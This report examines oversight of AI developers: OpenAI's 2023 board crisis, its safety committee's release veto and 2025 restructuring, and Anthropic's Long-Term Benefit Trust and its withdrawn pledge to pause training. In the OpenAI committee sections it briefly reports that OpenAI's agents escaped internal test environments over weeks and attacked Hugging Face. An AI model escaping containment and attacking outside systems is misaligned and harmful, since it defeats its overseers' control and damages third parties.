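The board's alternatives were poor. Shear might resign, and the merger talks had failed. The directors could still have refused to give way and let the company collapse. Sutskever testified that when executives told the board that a collapse would betray OpenAI's mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and he later voted to reinstate Altman because he feared for the company. A threat to let OpenAI fail had little credibility once one of the four directors was unwilling to carry it out.

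Under OpenAI's rules, only the directors could reinstate Altman or appoint their own successors. Microsoft's alternative was to rebuild the company at its own expense. This probably explains why the directors won any concessions at all.

### The settlement and the review

Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman resumed running the company with him, but neither regained his board seat. Murati became chief technology officer again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Summers and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined him, with Taylor as chair. OpenAI confirmed these terms on 29 November and said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote to staff that the company had not lost a single employee, so their threat to leave had worked without being carried out.

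The directors who had dismissed Altman made an outside investigation a condition of their departure, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, that the directors had the power to dismiss him, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

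Altman then rejoined the board, ending a concession that had kept him off it for less than four months. Three new directors joined with him, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in November. D'Angelo was still a director in May 2026.

The summary deserves some caution because the two men who oversaw the review owed their seats to the settlement, and OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he could not judge the investigation itself.

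Its account of the directors' motives is also open to question. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, whereas Fried and Reiter say that it was apparently based in part on safety. The difference is smaller than it appears, because a director could treat one of the complaints in Sutskever's document as a matter of either trust or safety. The complaint was that Altman had misled Murati about an internal safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, though Sutskever later conceded that he knew of the episode only secondhand. In any case, the board used a power to dismiss an executive and did not try to block a model. OpenAI introduced its explicit veto over releases later.

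### Could a better-prepared board have won?

The board may have lost because no board could have won without control of the compute and the staff. If so, better reasons would have made little difference, and even people who knew the evidence against Altman would have wanted him back once the company's survival was at stake. Alternatively, these directors may have lost because they prepared badly and said too little. If so, the people whose support they needed were open to persuasion and held back because they had not heard the board's reasons.

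A good deal of evidence suggests that the board prepared poorly. Shear and Nadella both asked for specifics, and Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The directors had a 52-page file but gave the public one sentence. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. At the trial, former directors and executives gave fuller accounts of Altman's alleged dishonesty and resistance to oversight (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026), but this was two and a half years after the dismissal, too late to help the board.

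However, by the time the staff were threatening to leave, explanation alone would probably not have saved the board's decision. The best evidence is the conduct of Murati and Sutskever, who would have learned nothing new from a longer public statement. Murati had supplied much of the file on Altman and testified that he was at times deceptive, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive. Sutskever had written the file and still voted to bring him back. Both said they feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

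Their behaviour reveals less about the other employees, who had not seen the file. The resignations on Friday don't settle the matter either, since they came within hours of a dismissal for which the board had given little reason, and we would expect them under either explanation. Microsoft's conduct is more informative. It publicly backed Murati on Friday, and on Sunday it promised to work with Shear while offering Altman a job. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, though McCauley recalled that he "wanted to restore things to as they had been". If most of the staff had stayed, Microsoft might well have accepted a new chief executive, despite its control of the compute.

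The claim that no board could have won is therefore too strong. Boards of ordinary companies dismiss chief executives even though staff are free to quit. OpenAI's case was unusual because nearly everyone could leave together for one employer. The directors might have reduced that danger by recruiting a committed successor, briefing Microsoft and giving employees specific reasons on the first day, but each step meant telling more people beforehand. Sutskever had kept his document from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Secrecy left the directors badly prepared, but they chose it partly because they doubted they could still use their formal power if Altman were warned.

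## OpenAI's release veto and its 2025 restructuring

On 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published guidelines for handling extreme risks from its most powerful systems. The guidelines gave the board an explicit right to veto a model's release even if management had judged the model safe, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported.

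The guidelines, which OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework, were company policy, so OpenAI could rewrite them. In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, but according to OpenAI (2024) the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

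OpenAI's leaders also had to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that the committee had already reviewed the evaluations of o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, before its launch. The duty to brief the committee may matter as much as the power to delay releases, since the 2023 board lacked such information.

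### The bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI was by then trying to change its legal structure. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. OpenAI first proposed a structure in which the charity would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, investigated. They supervise charities on the public's behalf and could have opposed the plan in court.

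OpenAI dropped that proposal and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a *public benefit corporation*, which is a company that has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

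The attorneys general had the most bargaining power before the deal closed, because a long court fight could have turned billions of dollars of investment into debt. They used it to obtain about 20 commitments. Once OpenAI had its new structure, it no longer needed their agreement, and they had to rely on those written commitments.

The foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N. Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, the foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but that power isn't described as "sole", so other shareholders might have a similar one. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell or merge the business, or to weaken the Class N shares. With some exceptions for acquisitions, it also needs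 approval to create new shares that vote on directors. These rights last as long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares, and only its board can give them up.

However, seven of the foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the company at closing. OpenAI argued that separate boards would lead to "fragmented governance". Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, said in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the overlap significantly undermines the foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. To replace the company's board, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves.

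The overlap has shrunk only slightly since. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks that buy OpenAI's services, joined both boards. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop training chatbots on human feedback. It announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. On joining, Christiano wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

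After Christiano's appointment, two of the foundation's 11 directors served only on the foundation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. The agreements required a second such director within a year. California's version called for a "current" director, and Christiano was new, but even the Report Card accepts that his appointment met the requirement. An outsider probably serves the requirement's purpose better than a sitting director would have.

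### What the committee can stop, and what it hears

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee's powers before a release are less clear. The California memorandum required the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right might cover training runs and internal use. The company had to send the contract to California's attorney general, but the public has not seen it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that follows the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never explained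 how it interprets "safety and security". The published terms specify only one order that the committee can give, a halt to a release.

That gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released the model, so the committee had no launch to block. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes or had any part in the decision to continue testing.

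The chair's right to information has a similar limit. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive and anything else they are sent about safety. But this right doesn't entitle him to hear about an incident that managers haven't reported to the directors. The committee can ask its own questions if it has the time and knows what to ask.

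Its members are part-time directors. The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". In Aghion and Tirole's model, a right holder with so little capacity to investigate mostly approves what the operator proposes.

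When they decide on safety and security, both the committee and the company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and D'Angelo, who joined the safety committee in 2024, personally owns shares in Cerebras. The rule depends on directors setting such interests aside, though his shares don't show that he has misjudged a release.

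### Who can enforce the terms

The California memorandum is a contract between the state's attorney general and OpenAI's charitable foundation, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights. It must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. The state has no veto over any of these changes, so to stop one beforehand the attorney general would have to go to court, in most cases within three weeks.

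He can, however, hire experts at the foundation's expense, and he kept all his other powers over charities. His promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a court would have to decide on a remedy. Delaware's attorney general can also act, as the legal representative of the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

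Users, employees and other members of the public cannot sue under the memorandum, which covers only its two parties. Musk's lawsuit relied instead on the law of charitable trusts. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, and that the jury's verdict would only advise the judge. After losing, he said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). His defeat does not show how an attorney general would fare with a similar complaint, because attorneys general have a legal role in supervising charities that he lacks.

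The foundation could enforce its contract against the company, but most of its directors would be suing a company they also run. In practice, enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the Report Card.

California can also enforce some of OpenAI's promises through SB 53. A developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework under this law in May 2026. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker, because the older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one is mostly about models that reach outside users. The fines apply to the new framework, and the broader Preparedness Framework remains company policy.

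### Two recorded delays

Shortly after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until the company had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether this had ever happened, because the committee's proceedings were confidential (The Independent, *Who is Zico Kolter?*). On 12 May 2026 he testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more data had also held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

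This is the best evidence that the veto works, but Kolter's published answers do not identify the models, give the length of the delays, or show whether the committee made its requests before or after the restructuring. Managers may have complied because they accepted the committee's authority, because a short delay did little harm, or because they had doubts of their own. A long delay to a commercially important model that management wanted to release would be a harder test. No such case had become public by December 2026.

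OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count as a use of the veto, as far as outsiders can tell. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This explanation came from management and didn't mention the committee. Сизов describes the committee as having the final say over releases such as Astra, so managers may have held the model back because they expected a refusal. That would leave few traces, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the veto had influenced the decision.

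### Microsoft and the clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's board once also had the formal right to decide when the company had reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The original licence held by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, did not cover AGI. If the board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose access to the technology from then on.

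A right of this kind can cover more than a veto over OpenAI's own releases, because Microsoft had its own copies of the models and its own data centres. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she thought the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology grew more powerful. The deployment predates the board's written veto, but even with that veto, only a term in Microsoft's own contract could have prevented it.

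Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the clause when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the terms they announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer trigger the clause by itself. Microsoft would also have lost less from a confirmed declaration than before, because its rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. A confirmed declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, which WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) describes as lasting until AGI. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

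Six months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies abolished the clause altogether.

| Subject | Before April 2026 | After April 2026 | Who gave something up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to the models | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, whatever OpenAI builds | Microsoft lost exclusivity; OpenAI lost the AGI clause |
| Selling OpenAI's products | Largely through Azure | Through any cloud, but on Azure first | Microsoft |
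| OpenAI's frontier research | Shared with Microsoft | Shared only as far as Microsoft needs it to sell products | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of sales, affected by AGI | 20% of sales until 2030, up to a cap | Microsoft accepted a cap; OpenAI lost a way to end the payments early |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None | OpenAI |

*OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* (The Decoder) reports that the licence runs through 2032, but *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that it continues after that year. In July 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a further revision, but Microsoft had already given up its exclusive rights to the models in April.

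"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, adding that Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would invoke the clause. This suggests that the clause had some force even though OpenAI never used it. But Microsoft's exclusivity was probably losing value anyway. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud as part of a $50 billion arrangement, and Microsoft had considered suing over it. By settling, Microsoft gave up a right that would have been costly, and perhaps difficult, to defend.

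The exchange looks worse for the charity's mission. The clause had allowed directors with a duty to humanity to keep the most powerful systems from a commercial partner, and in return OpenAI mainly received the freedom to sell more widely. The limit on sharing research reduces what Microsoft will learn about how future models are made, but it doesn't stop Microsoft from running them. Neither company has published the contract terms that determine whether the safety committee could make Microsoft withdraw a model it already has.

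OpenAI could secure this bargain partly because it no longer depended on one supplier. Microsoft had once been its exclusive cloud provider, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI was also renting from several others, which made it easier to leave Microsoft. Microsoft, meanwhile, relied heavily on OpenAI. An analysis of Microsoft's filings put the share of its AI business that depended on OpenAI at around 70% (cited in Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Microsoft has begun to reduce this dependence by developing frontier models that compete with OpenAI's (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

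Having more suppliers has made OpenAI less vulnerable to any one of them, but it has not made it freer to hold back a model. By December 2026 it had committed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Its annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The committee's members are not allowed to consider such facts when they decide on safety, but the managers who choose what to tell them will know what a delay would cost.

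### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Most critics of OpenAI's structure worry that the foundation will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argued on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum in May 2026 that it may also do too much. They call people like the foundation's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors without being accountable to them or having a financial stake in the result. Apart from the AI companies, they found only one firm with such guardians, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

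When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades any disputes stayed private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream there permanently, including in the territories Israel controls. The directors' decision had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

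Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In 2023 the directors nearly destroyed the company, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the restructuring "does little to reduce this risk". The foundation still appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions, its committee can block actions on safety grounds, and the law gives investors no protection when safety is at stake. They prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a large majority of shareholders can dismiss the guardians.

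The best reply is that the restructuring gave OpenAI's overseers a milder option than dismissing the chief executive, and more reason to be careful. The committee can hold back one model while everyone keeps their job, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it has done this without provoking a revolt. The foundation also owned 26% of the company at closing, a stake then worth about $130 billion, so it would lose heavily if the company collapsed. Because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, they are likely to hear management's objections before they act.

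Ben & Jerry's may also be weak evidence about the danger of guardians who act boldly. Its directors had a formal right, but they failed because Unilever owned the business and could make its own arrangement with the licensee. Their failure doesn't show that they would have done harm if Unilever had been unable to override them. OpenAI's foundation has a stronger legal position because it appoints the company's board, though it still depends on staff and suppliers to keep the company running.

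The same features that make a disastrous confrontation less likely also make it easier for the foundation to do nothing. A foundation with most of its wealth in one company has a reason to avoid hurting that company, whatever its directors' legal duties. At the time of the restructuring, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's two delays are now some evidence to the contrary. But the events of 2026 support Weissman's worry more than Fried and Reiter's. The known delays caused no upheaval, while OpenAI's agents spent weeks getting out of their test environments and the committee is not publicly known to have intervened.

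## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its withdrawn pledge to pause

Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the company it oversees. Anthropic gave a similar oversight role to outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which still has the right to elect most of Anthropic's board. In 2023 Anthropic also pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026 under a procedure that gave the trustees no veto.

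### One share, four directors

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. At the end of a funding round in 2023, it changed its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, a number that would rise with time and with the money Anthropic raised. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule as one of five directors, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

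The trust was slow to use this right in full. Its appointees first formed a majority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had joined the board. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board. The trust had appointed three of the remaining directors: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Because the trust had not filled the empty seat, a split between the two groups would have been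 a tie, and Amodei's side would have won.

The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and hold no shares in Anthropic. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists four as of October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. The original five included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

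*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share-offering document, describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees may be well suited to choosing directors, but judging whether a model is safe takes different expertise, and they probably rely on Anthropic's staff for it.

### What the trustees cannot order

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Their stock generally lets them vote only on their own directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

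If the trustees wanted to stop a release, they would first have to hear about it and then persuade a majority of the board. The directors they elected have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and might reasonably disagree with the trustees. The trustees could then replace those directors, but they would have to find willing successors while the launch went ahead. A new board could still withdraw a hosted model after its launch. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can order a halt itself.

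The threat of removal may influence directors even if the trustees never carry it out. But removal is a drastic response to a small dispute, and a board that expects the trustees to reserve it for a crisis can safely ignore them on lesser matters.

The charter that loops examined entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trustees would then have to act through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. If that means a direct veto, it goes beyond the registration statement's summary of the trust's powers.

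Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee for directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. Narasimhan and Liddell, both trust appointees, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee.

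### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic announced this in 2023 and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but it published neither the percentages nor the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that anyone who read the agreement would find it obvious that the trust had no real power. The charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, and converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

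Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among 33 exhibits to the filing. The filing also set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
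| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters and the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | The same matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

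*Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' Class E stock votes only on limited matters, presumably including this one. In 2023 the danger seemed to be that investors would remove trustees who cost them money. If that conclusion is right, the managers and staff whom the trustees are supposed to check are now best placed to remove them.

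Employees might protect the mission better than outside investors would. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, which weakens their financial motive. But an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the votes, and staff who disagree with the founders may well be the ones who leave. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI also suggests that employees will side with a chief executive against his overseers if they think the company is at risk.

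The founders' special Class F share will lapse when most of them have left, and the employees' stock will lapse with it. The trust would then have the most influence on the board. Directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder would need longer to replace them. For now, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each also holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

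### What the share offering shows about investors and suppliers

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, not counting stock options and similar claims. At that price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Both companies hold non-voting stock, so neither can outvote the trust or the founders.

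Anthropic's cloud providers have influence over it through contracts. In the October filing, Anthropic disclosed that it would spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". By the amended filing of 2 November, its purchase and lease commitments had reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within a year, or roughly $190 million a day. If Anthropic paused training, it would still need much of this compute to serve customers, but it would also have to pay for whatever it left idle.

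Some suppliers also finance Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips, and Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't work out how long a delay would have to be to put that money at risk. Chipmakers and cloud companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public offering.

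None of this gives a supplier the formal right to forbid a pause, and Anthropic could afford a short one, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. But the contracts penalise delay automatically, while the trustees have to organise a majority of directors to get a pause.

### From a duty to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards at each. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if model development got ahead of the safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a critic who heard from employees, on more than a dozen occasions,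 that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew bind him before they passed the sirens.

The pledge to pause always had exceptions. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, published in October 2024, added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the ground that this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

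Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception the general rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

Under the earlier policy, only the board could make changes, and it had to consult the trust first. The trustees had no veto. They also could not have relied on the directors they had appointed to block the change, because those directors did not form a majority until April, two months later.

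Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose the means to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

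These reasons have some force. If two developers are equally close to a dangerous capability, a pause by one delays its arrival only slightly. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when competition discourages pausing. The new condition removes the promise in those circumstances. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and leads in this industry are short. In late October 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* judged that Anthropic again had clearly the best model available after a rough patch in the third quarter, and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next models appeared.

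Another objection is to the loss of fixed thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in Time that danger might now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A vague rule is also easier to satisfy and gives staff or trustees less to cite when they want to object.

Commercial pressure would explain the change as well as Anthropic's stated reasons do. The two are hard to separate because a company that falls behind loses both revenue and influence over safety. Anthropic published the 2024 footnote well before the change, which is some evidence that the reasoning was sincere. Anthropic also kept to the policy when complying was manageable. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next safety level. But the pledge was never tested by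 a long pause that Anthropic did not want.

### What would have made the pledge harder to withdraw

The pledge had a commitment problem from the start. It brought Anthropic goodwill and recruits immediately in 2023, but any harm to the company from pausing would come later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by 2026 pausing would do the company 30 units of harm, while withdrawing the pledge would do 10 through lost trust. The company would then withdraw the pledge. To prevent this, someone would have to increase the harm from withdrawing by more than 20 units or reduce the harm from pausing to below 10.

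A forfeit could raise the cost of withdrawal. If Anthropic had to pay an outside party 25 for abandoning the pledge, withdrawal would cost 35 in total and pausing would be cheaper. But a recipient interested only in money gets nothing if Anthropic pauses, so it would accept 15 to waive the forfeit. Withdrawal would then cost Anthropic 25 in total, and both would be better off, but the public would lose the pause. Renegotiation in Grossman and Hart's model has the same weakness. The forfeit works only if its holder cares about the pause itself or cannot waive it.

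The trustees fit that description better than most, because they have no shares in the company. If the policy had required their consent before it could be weakened, Anthropic would have had to convince people with no financial reason to agree. They might have agreed anyway, since Anthropic's argument about competitors does not depend on money. And if the founders and employees can overrule the trust, its veto would be limited by the terms on which they can do so.

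A rule delaying any weakening of the policy by a year, and limiting it to models whose training starts after that, would also have helped. It would have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge just as it began to bind, and given employees, customers and officials time to organise. Weingast's model requires a shared breach to rally against, and these groups had none because Anthropic changed its policy through the proper procedure. California's SB 53 has a similar gap because it does not forbid a developer from replacing its published safety framework with a weaker one.

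Reducing the harm a pause would do to Anthropic would answer the company's own objection most directly. If its main competitors had to stop at the same time, and each could check on the others, a pause might set it back 5 instead of 30, and the fear of losing trust would be enough to make it keep its word. Anthropic now favours something like this. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it will unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company, but treats the rest of its proposal to pace AI development as a matter for the whole industry.

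On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei still made a promise that did not depend on what competitors did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He did not name a threshold that would trigger a delay or give anyone outside the company the right to demand one.

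## Military contracts: usage limits and who runs the model

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training on 24 February 2026. Two days later it refused to drop two limits on what the US military could do with Claude. The government responded by banning Claude from federal agencies and telling defence contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. In this dispute, the developer's formal right was a contractual restriction on a government customer.

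### Two limits and a deadline

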